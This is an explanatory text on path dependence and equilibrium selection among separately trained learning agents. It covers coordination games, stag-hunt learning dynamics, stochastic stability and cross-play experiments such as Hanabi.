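# Path dependence and equilibrium selection among independently trained agents

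## Several equilibria and separate training: the problem and its vocabulary

Many interactions have more than one stable outcome. Traffic is equally safe whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, and nothing about roads or cars determines which side people use. Equilibrium selection is the process or rule by which the parties end up at one of these outcomes. Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the starting state or on chance events along the way, as well as on the rules and payoffs.

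Economists and philosophers developed both ideas with people in mind, but the ideas also apply to artificial agents that learn. Companies train such agents separately and then release them into the same world. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, point to self-driving cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which have to share roads, and to programming tools in which language models from several providers work on the same code. If one company's agents have settled on the equivalent of "left" and another's on "right", each group does well on its own but fails to coordinate with the other.

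### Games, equilibria and conventions

A game, in the technical sense, specifies who the players are, what each can do, and what payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical note, uses about the simplest game that fits driving. Two drivers each pick a side of the road, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise.

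| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is an equilibrium for both drivers to keep left, because a driver who switches alone gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third, worse equilibrium, each driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. They choose different sides half the time, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

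A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others follow it. David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out its conditions. On this analysis, everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. Everyone prefers general conformity, given that nearly all the others conform. There is also some rival pattern that everyone would have preferred to follow if nearly all the others had followed it, which is why conventions are arbitrary. Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) defines a convention more briefly as behavior that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing."

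Players can coordinate by doing different things, as when one dancer steps forward while the other steps back. Many conventions concern the meaning of signals, where any signal will work as long as sender and receiver interpret it the same way. The equilibria may not be equally good. In the stag hunt, a game often used in the theory of learning, one equilibrium has a higher payoff and the other is safer.

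### Learning agents, self-play and cross-play

A learning agent adjusts its behavior based on results. In reinforcement learning, it plays a game repeatedly, and the training procedure makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns whatever the agent has observed so far into an action or into probabilities of actions. A neural network usually stores the policy in a large set of numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, and later steps of training also use random numbers, for instance when the agent tries out actions. The seed is the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run, including the initial weights. Two training runs that use the same code but different seeds are about as similar in setup as separate training runs can be.

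Self-play (SP) means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. It produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. Arbitrary habits do no harm in those games because all optimal strategies in a two-player game of pure conflict are interchangeable, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Cooperative games lack this property. Treutlein and colleagues imagine robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Self-play teaches each robot one side at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Cross-play (XP) exposes this problem by testing separately trained agents together.

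*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) treats the habits that cooperative agents pick up in self-play as conventions in Lewis's sense. These habits seem to fit the core of his idea, a self-sustaining pattern with workable alternatives. They fit less well with his further requirement that everybody know about everybody's expectations, since a network that swerves left need not represent anyone's expectations.

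### A worked example

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game that illustrates most of the problem. Two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the number in the corresponding cell of the payoff table.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
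| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best score is 2, and there are two ways to get it: both agents always play the first action, or both always play the second. A self-play run that finds the best score must end at one of these. The payoffs favor neither, since swapping the names "first" and "second" leaves the table unchanged. A relabelling that leaves the game unchanged is called a symmetry, and agents that settle on one of the two actions have broken it.

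Suppose many developers train agents this way and half of the agents end up on each action. An agent scores 2 when it meets one that takes the same action, and −2, the worst result in the table, when it meets one that takes the other action. In a large population the two kinds of meeting are equally common, so the average score is 0.

The third action pays 1 whatever the partner does. Two agents that always play it are also in equilibrium, but only weakly, because every action pays 1 against such a partner and neither agent gains or loses by switching. Self-play agents score 2 with their own copies but 0 with strangers, so a developer who tests agents only against their own copies will rank the two designs in the wrong order for play with strangers.

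If a share p of possible partners play the first action and the rest play the second, the first action earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average. This exceeds the safe action's payoff of 1 only when p is above three quarters, so a bare majority is not enough to make the first action better than the safe one.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers usually present such results as a square table, the cross-play matrix, with one row and one column for each training run. Each cell holds the average score when the row's agent takes the first seat and the column's agent takes the second. Here is the matrix for four self-play runs of the game above, where runs A and B happened to learn the first action and runs C and D the second.

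| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **C** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| **D** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows self-play, which averages 2. The other twelve cells show cross-play. Four of them are 2 and eight are −2, so they average about −0.67. The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference between the two averages, here about 2.67. As the number of runs grows, the cross-play average approaches 0 and the gap approaches 2.

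In many games the seats differ, because one player moves first or sees something the other doesn't. J(x, y) is the average score when policy x takes the first seat and policy y the second. Each run produces one policy for each seat, so the cross-play score of runs A and B averages over the two ways to fill one seat from each run: XP(A, B) = ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)], where A₁ is run A's policy for the first seat.

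A small matrix can mislead because its few runs may all pick the same side by chance. If four runs each pick a side by a fair coin toss, this happens one time in eight, and the researcher sees no gap. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, report that real cross-play scores also tend to cluster at a few separate levels, and warn that researchers need enough seeds to sample every cluster. A small gap does not prove skill either, since agents that play badly with everyone have no gap. Wolski and colleagues therefore discard training set-ups whose self-play score is too low before comparing the rest.

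Some agents do not fit into a single block of the matrix. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions as sets of policies that score well together and lets the sets overlap, since an adaptive agent may use whichever convention its partner uses. Such an agent is like a bilingual speaker among people who know only English or only French.

The most common version of the test is inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from runs of one training method that differ only in their seed. Agents from different companies differ in much more than the seed. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, defend the test as an easy proxy, because agents that fail with others trained by the same method are unlikely to succeed with agents from a different process, let alone with people. But success across seeds doesn't show what happens when the code, data or method changes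 as well.

### Where path dependence comes from

Path dependence can come from an agent's initial weights, its training partners, or its interactions after training. Initial weights that lean slightly towards one convention can lead the whole training run to it. An agent that learns among drivers who keep right will learn to keep right, very likely whatever its initial weights were, and its partners' convention has its own history. An agent that goes on learning after training, or that keeps a record of past meetings, can come to behave differently because of whom it met and in what order. Young describes human conventions as forming this way, through the accumulation of many precedents, and illustrates this with the evolution of driving conventions in Europe.

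The three can act together, but an experiment usually isolates one. For example, inter-seed cross-play with fixed policies rules out any effect of history after training.

### Sensitivity to the starting state and sensitivity to chance

Training runs can end differently for two reasons that look alike if you see only the results. One is sensitivity to the starting state, which means that runs can end differently because they started differently. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a left-or-right game in which matching pays +1 and failing to match pays −1. Suppose an agent in self-play begins by going left with probability p. Going left then earns 2p − 1 on average, and going right earns 1 − 2p. If p is 0.51, left earns slightly more, so a learning rule that follows the average payoffs exactly will raise p. That increases the advantage of going left, and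 p keeps rising until the agent always goes left. If p starts at 0.49, the same rule leads the agent to always go right. Anyone who knew the starting value of p could have predicted either result.

Practical learning rules estimate the averages from a sample of plays, so a few lucky matches on the right can carry an agent that began at 0.51 across to the other side. Runs from the same starting state, here the same p, can therefore end differently because of random events. This is called sensitivity to chance.

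Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that people often confuse the two. He also separates history that affects the next step from history that affects the long run, using urns as an example. An urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and each ball drawn goes back with a new ball of the opposite color. Every draw depends on earlier draws, but the mixture always moves back towards half and half. If the new ball has the same color instead, a few early draws can shift the mixture permanently. An experiment can therefore show that agents react to their past without showing that the past determines where they end up.

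A new seed changes both the initial weights and the later random events, so comparing seeds cannot separate sensitivity to each. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated them in *The Butterfly Effect* by copying a network partway through training, slightly changing the weights of one copy, and training both copies with identical randomness from then on. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably sent the copies to different solutions. The effect faded quickly as training went on. Networks pre-trained on other data were more stable by orders of magnitude, although extra pre-training made some language models less stable.

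These networks were trained on images and text and were never paired in a game. Kwok and colleagues compared their weights, their internal representations and the rise in error along the straight line between their weights. Two networks can differ in all these respects and still swerve the same way. The experiment shows that the starting state alone can make runs diverge, but it doesn't show that they adopt rival conventions.

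If the starting state determines which convention training produces, developers who build on the same pre-trained model might end up with the same one without trying, and an inspector could in principle predict it. A shared starting point guarantees neither agreement nor predictability if the convention depends on chance.

### The zero-shot coordination problem

People often coordinate with strangers without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked subjects when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York City if the two could not communicate, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out like this a focal point. Lewis used the idea to explain how conventions begin and then gain strength from precedent. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead tried to derive a single equilibrium from the payoffs and the players' rationality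 alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with their theory using two friends who must choose between two equally good restaurants. Under the theory, each friend picks at random, so they miss each other half the time unless something other than the payoffs breaks the tie.

Hu and colleagues framed this as an engineering problem in 2020. Several designers separately build agents that will have to work together in cooperative games nobody can specify in advance, such as cars from different firms meeting in novel traffic situations. The designers may agree beforehand on a general learning rule, but they are not allowed to coordinate the strategies it produces, and they have no common labels for states and actions. The agents then meet once, with no time to adapt. The problem is to decide which learning rule the designers should choose.

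The paper illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two strangers trained separately this way match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the right choice for strangers because it is the only one both can single out without labels, but self-play would never choose it. The paper's learning rule, Other-Play, finds that lever by training agents with randomly relabelled partners.

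Researchers still disagree about how much prior agreement to allow. Treutlein and colleagues proved that the best algorithm under the no-labels assumption breaks ties by an arbitrary rule fixed in advance, which is the kind of private arrangement the problem was meant to exclude. They would let designers share high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, instead give agents shared conventions in plain language, as human players of the cooperative card game Hanabi often agree on conventions before a game.

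These terms need further adjustment for language models, which can play from a written description without being trained on the game. Hayler and colleagues treat a single generated response as equivalent to a training run. When a coding agent writes a program for both seats, that program's score is the self-play score, and the score from combining two programs is the cross-play score. When a model chooses its moves one at a time, self-play means two instances of the same model in different roles. The written description also names the levers, which brings back the focal points that Hu and colleagues had ruled out. A name can be a focal point, provided that the other company's model singles out the same one.

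## What theory says about which equilibrium learning reaches

Focal points depend on names and shared culture. A large body of theory leaves those out and derives where agents end up from only the payoffs, a starting state and a rule by which the agents adjust. In small games you can do this exactly, often with simple arithmetic. The stag hunt is a good first example because its two equilibria differ in their payoffs as well as their labels.

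### A stag hunt with numbers

Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. They can catch a stag only together, and it is worth 4 to each of them. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, use these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
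|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare alone gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone gets 0 instead of 3.

Suppose one hunter expects the other to hunt stag with probability p. Stag earns 4p on average and hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the two are equally good. This gives a third equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4 and earns 3 on average.

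An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does, which here means stag. An action is risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff for a player who has no idea what the other will do and so gives each action a chance of one half. Such a hunter expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is risk-dominant. In a game like this one, stag is risk-dominant only if the threshold is below one half. If a hare were worth 1.5, the threshold would fall to 3/8 and stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

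### Two starting points and two basins

In a large population, hunters meet at random and a share p of them hunt stag. Under the best-response dynamic, hunters who revise their choice pick whatever does best against the current population. If 70% hunt stag, the expected payoff is 2.8 from stag and 3 from hare, so revisers pick hare. That lowers p and makes stag even less attractive, so eventually everyone hunts hare. If 80% hunt stag, the expected payoff from stag is 3.2, so revisers pick stag and eventually everyone hunts it.

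The replicator dynamic, which comes from biology, is more gradual. In each round it multiplies the share of stag hunters by the ratio of their payoff to the population's average payoff. If 80% of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 3.2 and the average is 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.16, so the new share is 0.8 × 3.2/3.16, or 81.0%. If 70% hunts stag, stag hunters earn 2.8 against an average of 2.86, and their share falls to 68.5%.

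| Round | Start at 70% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 93.9% |

Chance plays no part here, so the starting state alone determines which equilibrium learning reaches. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which learning leads to that equilibrium. On the line from 0 to 1, hare's basin runs from 0 up to 3/4, and stag's is the remaining quarter.

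For two individual learners, let x be the first agent's probability of hunting stag and y the second's, so each pair of policies is a point in the unit square. The first agent earns 3 + x(4y − 3) on average. A gradient learner moves its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff, so x changes at the rate 4y − 3 and, by the same reasoning, y changes at the rate 4x − 3. The sum x + y therefore changes at the rate 4(x + y) − 6, so it grows if it starts above 1.5 and shrinks if it starts below. Stag's basin is the triangle above the line x + y = 1.5, which covers an eighth of the square. If one agent starts at 0.95, both learn to hunt stag when the other starts at 0.6, but both learn to hunt hare when the other starts at 0.5.

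If the starting point is uniformly random, the probability of reaching an equilibrium is the share of starting points in its basin. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses basin sizes this way to predict how well learners do on average. In the square above, learners should reach stag one time in eight and get an average payoff of 3.125.

The basins depend on the learning rule as well as on the game. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) maps the basins of a stag hunt by starting learners from 441 points on a grid. Ordinary policy gradient, the standard method in reinforcement learning, led to stag from 27.0% of the starting points, compared with 42.6% for a rule that also accounts for the partner's learning. Starting points near the boundary under ordinary policy gradient switched to stag under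 the second rule.

Some equilibria have essentially no basin of attraction. Under the dynamics above, the mixed equilibrium at 3/4 is unstable, so any small deviation leads learners away from it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs a game in which the worst pure-strategy equilibrium maximizes a quantity that gradient-like learning always lowers. Learners that start by giving every option some probability can never approach that equilibrium. A list of a game's equilibria can therefore include outcomes that such learners never reach.

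### How the spread of beliefs moves the boundary

Agents in real populations rarely all start with the same belief. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, studied how these differences affect learning. They modeled two populations whose agents learn by smooth fictitious play, in which each agent forms a belief from a running count of the other population's past actions, then usually picks the best action given that belief.

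In their version of the stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. If the two choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter 0. For an agent who believes its partner will hunt stag with probability p, stag is better when 4p exceeds 1 + p, which means p must be above 1/3. The researchers set the average initial belief in stag at 0.3 and varied only the spread around it. Populations with a small spread ended at hare, and those with a large spread ended at stag. The researchers also proved that the spread always dies out, with its variance shrinking roughly as the inverse square of time. All the agents in a population therefore end up with the same belief, and an observer can't tell from those final beliefs what tipped the outcome.

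A simplified version, in which agents always choose the best action given their belief, shows why. If everyone believes 0.3, nobody hunts stag, so everyone sees only hare hunters and beliefs fall to zero. If instead half believe 0.1 and half believe 0.5, the average is still 0.3, but the optimistic half is above 1/3 and hunts stag. Everyone then sees half the agents hunting stag. The pessimists' beliefs rise towards 0.5, and the pessimists start hunting stag too once their beliefs pass 1/3.

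Hu, Soh and Piliouras's conclusion that varied beliefs help populations reach the better equilibrium seems too general. They describe hare as risk-dominant in their game, but under the payoffs they print, a hunter whose partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 1.5 from hare, so stag is both the better equilibrium and the risk-dominant one.

In the game with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, the same kind of spread does harm. If everyone believes 0.8, everyone hunts stag. If half believe 0.6 and half believe 1, only half hunt stag, the optimists' beliefs fall below 3/4, and everyone ends up at hare. An even spread pushes behavior towards half and half, and from there the population goes to the risk-dominant equilibrium. An uneven spread can do the opposite. If 90% believe 0.76 and the rest believe 0.16, the average is only 0.7, but 90% hunt stag and the others follow. You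 therefore can't tell from the average belief alone which side of the boundary a population is on.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

If agents always follow the learning rule, the starting state determines which equilibrium they reach. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that if agents occasionally deviate from the rule, the starting state no longer determines the equilibrium in the long run. Young published a closely related result the same year.

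In a population of 20 hunters, each plays against all the others. The state of the population is the number of stag hunters, from 0 to 20. Without mistakes, the population stays at 0 or 20 forever once it gets there. If every hunter has a small chance of making a mistake in every round, the population can eventually get from any state to any other. By a standard theorem on random processes, the fraction of time it spends in each state then settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting state. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in one state or a few, which economists call stochastically stable.

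The number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium determines which state is stable. A hunter faces 19 others and prefers stag if more than three quarters of them, meaning at least 15, hunt stag.

- From all hare, 15 hunters must switch by mistake before another hunter wants to join them.
- From all stag, 5 mistakes are enough. The remaining stag hunters then see only 14 others hunting stag, and hare becomes their better choice.

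If each mistake has probability ε, the chance of leaving hare is on the order of ε¹⁵ and the chance of leaving stag is on the order of ε⁵. As ε shrinks, leaving hare becomes less likely relative to leaving stag, so for small ε the population spends almost all its time at hare in the long run. The same reasoning applies to the risk-dominant equilibrium in any two-action coordination game of this type, provided the population is large enough that rounding doesn't matter.

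The argument depends on mistakes being about equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question this assumption. If mistakes represent experiments, agents who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. They proved that rare mistakes can support any long-run outcome that was possible without them, if the mistake rates are suitably chosen for each state.

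In the example with 20 hunters, suppose mistakes have probability δ near the stag equilibrium and ε near the hare equilibrium. Stag then wins in the long run if δ⁵ is much smaller than ε¹⁵, so δ must be smaller than ε³. If hare hunters err once in a hundred rounds, stag hunters would have to err less than once in a million. Making stag hunters ten times more careful would not change the limit, because a constant factor drops out as mistakes become rarer. The prediction therefore holds when error rates differ modestly, but can fail when they approach zero at different speeds.

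### Waiting times and neighbors

A population can take a very long time to reach the equilibrium predicted for the long run. If each of the 20 hunters errs with probability 1/100 in each round and corrects the error in the next, the chance that at least five err together is about 1.4 in a million, so a population that begins at stag will typically stay there for about 700,000 rounds. Leaving hare would take more than 10²⁵ rounds. With 200 hunters, leaving stag requires 50 simultaneous mistakes and takes about 10⁵³ rounds, so no one will ever see the predicted switch, even though the theorem is still true.

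Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, drew the same conclusion for large populations in which everyone may meet everyone, where play "is determined largely by historical factors." He also showed that this can change a great deal when agents interact only with a few neighbors.

If the 20 hunters stand in a ring and each plays only with the two beside them, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbor averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and switches to hare. So if two adjacent hunters hunt hare by mistake in the same round, they keep doing so, and one more hunter joins them on each side every round. The ring has 20 adjacent pairs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of erring together in a given round, so the average wait is about 500 rounds, and hare takes over in nine more. A group of stag hunters in a ring of hare hunters shrinks from its edges. A ring of 200 has more pairs,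 so the wait is only about 50 rounds, and hare then takes at most another hundred or so to spread.

Weidenholzer's (2010) survey of this literature, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, adds some qualifications. In games with three actions, local and global interaction can lead to different outcomes. The result also changes if agents can choose where they play, because stag hunters then move away from hare hunters instead of copying them, and the places where people hunt hare empty out. If some agents cannot move, both conventions may coexist.

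Whether history matters over a realistic period therefore depends on who meets whom. If each agent may meet any of thousands of others, the population will probably keep the convention it started with. Agents that deal with a few regular partners may soon reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if they started at the better one.

### Lock-in: when early chance is never forgotten

In another family of models, the effect of early chance never wears off. The simplest is the Pólya urn, a version of the urn described earlier. Each drawn ball goes back with another of the same color. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball. After two draws, the chances of having added two red balls, one of each, or two blue balls are each 1/3. After n draws, all n + 1 possible mixtures are equally likely. The share of red eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The first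 draw moves it from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied the idea to competing technologies in 1989. In his model, adopters arrive in random order, half prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose an adopter's favorite is worth 2 extra to them, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. While the lead is small, people choose their favorite, and the lead wanders at random. Once a technology is five adopters ahead, its advantage of 2.5 outweighs personal preference, and everyone chooses it from then on. This takes 25 arrivals on average, and the order of those early arrivals permanently determines which technology wins.

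The conclusions are opposite because they rest on different assumptions about whether the number of mistakes needed to switch outcomes grows over time. In the population of 20 hunters, it always takes 5 or 15 mistakes to leave an equilibrium, so that many will eventually happen. In Arthur's model, the lead grows with every new adopter, so even if adopters sometimes erred, undoing it would take more and more errors and might never happen.

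Learning agents can resemble either case. In smooth fictitious play, each new observation has less influence than the one before, as in the urn. In Q-learning, a common method, an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) shows that when Q-learning uses a constant learning rate, old payoffs lose influence exponentially. But an agent can remain in the basin its past led it to, even after it has lost its record of that past. Once a developer stops training and releases a fixed policy, later mistakes can't change the policy.

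Learning can be free of path dependence even when a game has several equilibria. Leonardos and colleagues studied networks of agents in direct competition, where there can be infinitely many equilibria. They found that if every agent keeps exploring, Q-learning reaches the same outcome from every starting point that gives all actions some probability. This is not guaranteed in general for games in which agents gain by matching one another.

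### Learning rules that select

If the basins depend on the learning rule, a designer might choose a rule that leads to the good equilibrium. Yang and Wu propose one that does so in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0. Each agent holds a belief about the other and plays a near-best reply to it for a long stretch, then sometimes tests the belief against what the other agent did. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If it passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability ξ raised to the power of the agent's payoff, where ξ is small, so agents with higher payoffs explore less.

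With ξ at 0.1, an agent at the stag equilibrium explores about once in 10,000 opportunities, and an agent at hare about once in 1,000. Unlike in the model of rare mistakes, one explorer can unsettle an equilibrium, because its new behavior makes the other agent's belief fail the next test. The agents therefore leave hare more easily than stag, and as ξ shrinks, they spend nearly all their time at stag. In general, this rule leads agents to the equilibrium where the worst-off player's payoff is highest.

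Another of their examples shows how sensitive the outcome can be to small differences in exploration. Two players want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other football. Each gets 2 if they go together to their own favorite, 1 if they go together to the other's favorite, and 0 if they go to different places. When both follow the same exploration formula, the two equilibria are equally stable. Subtracting 0.1 from the payoff in the football fan's formula makes that player explore slightly more, and in the long run the pair then almost always watches football. A developer that knew its rivals' exploration rules could therefore gain by adjusting its own.

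*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) extends the result to games whose state changes as the agents act and applies the theory to learned collusion.

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general method. One part of its algorithm, the critic, estimates the value of each combination of actions in each situation. The other part, the actor, treats those estimates as the payoffs of a small game and applies a classical learning rule to that game. The full algorithm then selects among equilibria in the same way as the classical rule.

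Two learning rules led to different equilibria in a two-stage stag hunt, where successful stag hunters earn 3.75 each and a pair of hare hunters earn 1 each. Under log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action and usually picks the better one, and worse choices become rarer as the noise falls. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, play concentrated on hare. The other rule gives each agent a mood. A contented agent nearly always repeats its last action, while a discontented one picks at random and is more likely to become content after a high reward. Under this rule, play concentrated on stag. The game and the initial policies were the same, so the difference came from the learning rule.

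You can check the result for log-linear learning by hand in the game with payoffs 4, 3 and 0. The stag hunt is a potential game: when one agent alone switches, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly the amount that agent gains. If the potential is 0 when the hunters choose differently, it is 4 − 3 = 1 when both hunt stag and 3 − 0 = 3 when both hunt hare. Under log-linear learning with noise ε, the time spent in each state is proportional to 1/ε raised to the power of the potential. With ε at 0.1, the relative times are 10 for both hunting stag, 1,000 for both hunting hare and 1 for each mismatch, so both hunt hare about 99% of the time.

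Risk aversion can also determine which equilibrium learners reach. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports on a stag hunt in a 9 × 9 grid world, where hares are close to the starting positions and stags are in the corners. Strongly risk-averse learners converged to hare, while those with little risk aversion converged to stag. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) instead changes the gradient so that hare is no longer stable under learning. Across twelve starting points, ordinary gradient play reached hare from some and stag from others, while the modified rule reached stag from all twelve.

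### What the theorems assume

Nearly all these results concern agents that learn together, but agents from different companies learn separately and meet later. Suppose one company trains its agents with a rule that selects stag and another with a rule that selects hare. The theorem for each rule correctly predicts what happens within that company, but when agents from the two companies meet, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3.

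If the two then keep learning by gradient, they start from x = 1 and y = 0. The sum is 1, which is below 1.5, so both end up hunting hare. Similarly, when two large populations merge, stag hunting survives under the best-response dynamic only if more than three quarters of the combined population hunted stag at the start.

Most of the proofs also assume that every agent uses the same type of rule. *Conventions Revisited* relaxes this assumption and shows that any mix of rules leaves the same convention stable in the long run, provided that all the rules satisfy a certain asymmetry condition. This is encouraging for mixed populations, but checking the condition requires knowing the rules, and companies seldom publish the ones their agents use.

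The games are small, and the guarantees apply in the limit as play continues forever and noise shrinks to zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't establish how fast learning converges. Their algorithm also has to observe every agent's actions and store a value for each combination of them. With ten agents and ten actions each, that is ten billion values for every situation. It is also unclear whether language models learn in any of these ways. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language-model agents in coordination games, treats the classical theories as useful reference points but notes that they don't establish that such agents update their beliefs as the theories describe.

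Even a perfectly suitable theorem could not predict whether drivers will settle on the left or the right, because the two equilibria have the same payoffs and risk. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* proves a version of this for gradient methods, showing that a fixed rule that treats relabelled games alike makes both equilibria equally stable. Rare mistakes don't favour either side, since it takes about ten of them to move a population of 20 drivers off the left or off the right. Over the very long run, two such populations that never meet would each spend half their time on the left, but at any given moment they would be as likely to be on different sides as on the same side.

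## Experiments that change only the seed: self-play agents paired with strangers

In theory, groups that learn apart will often settle on different conventions when the payoffs favor none of them. Researchers use inter-seed cross-play to measure how much this lowers performance in games too complicated to solve by hand. After training, they freeze the policies and have each agent play hundreds or thousands of games with its own training partner and with agents from the other runs. In the simplest version, the agents train by plain self-play, with nothing added to help them play with strangers.

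### Hanabi in 2020

In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. The cards come in five colors, and the players must build a stack of each color in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one color or rank. The game ends early if the players make three mistakes. Hints are limited, so players benefit from using them to convey more than their literal meaning.

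Hu and colleagues trained twelve models with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. The models averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with one another. Leaving out the worst model raised the cross-play average only to 3.02, so a single bad run doesn't explain the low score.

The researchers then looked at how the agents responded to each hint. One agent hinted the fifth color when it wanted its partner to discard their first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Nothing in the rules connects a color with a position in the hand, so a newcomer can't work out either meaning. The players lose a life when one of them plays the wrong card.

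The often-quoted score of 2.52 doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone, because the twelve models used four network architectures, with three seeds for each. The same paper reports that a previously published self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. The researchers had picked that agent for its high cross-play score, so it isn't typical. Still, separately trained self-play agents evidently don't always fail as badly as the twelve models did.

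### How an accident becomes a code

A small guessing game used by Forkel and colleagues shows how such codes form. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and sends Bob the signal "on" or "off". Bob sees only the signal and guesses the animal. Both get 10 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong.

Suppose Alice's random initial weights make her signal "on" for 55% of cats and 50% of dogs. The code then develops as follows:

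1. After "on", the chance of a cat is 55/105, or about 52%. Guessing "cat" earns Bob about 0.5 on average and guessing "dog" loses as much. After "off", "dog" is the slightly better guess. Training therefore shifts Bob towards "cat" after "on" and "dog" after "off".
2. Suppose Bob now makes these guesses 60% of the time. When Alice sees a cat, "on" earns her 6 − 4 = 2 on average and "off" earns −2. When she sees a dog, "off" earns 2 and "on" earns −2. Training strengthens her slight habit with cats and gives her a matching one with dogs.
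3. Once Alice follows this pattern 80% of the time, Bob's best guesses earn 6 on average, so he learns them faster still.
4. In the end Alice always signals "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog, Bob always guesses accordingly, and they get 10 every time. If either reversed the code alone, both would get −10, so the code is an equilibrium.

If Alice had started with "on" for 45% of cats, the same steps would have produced the opposite code. A streak of lucky guesses early in training could also produce it. When an Alice from one run is paired with a Bob from another, they get 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't, which averages 0 over many runs.

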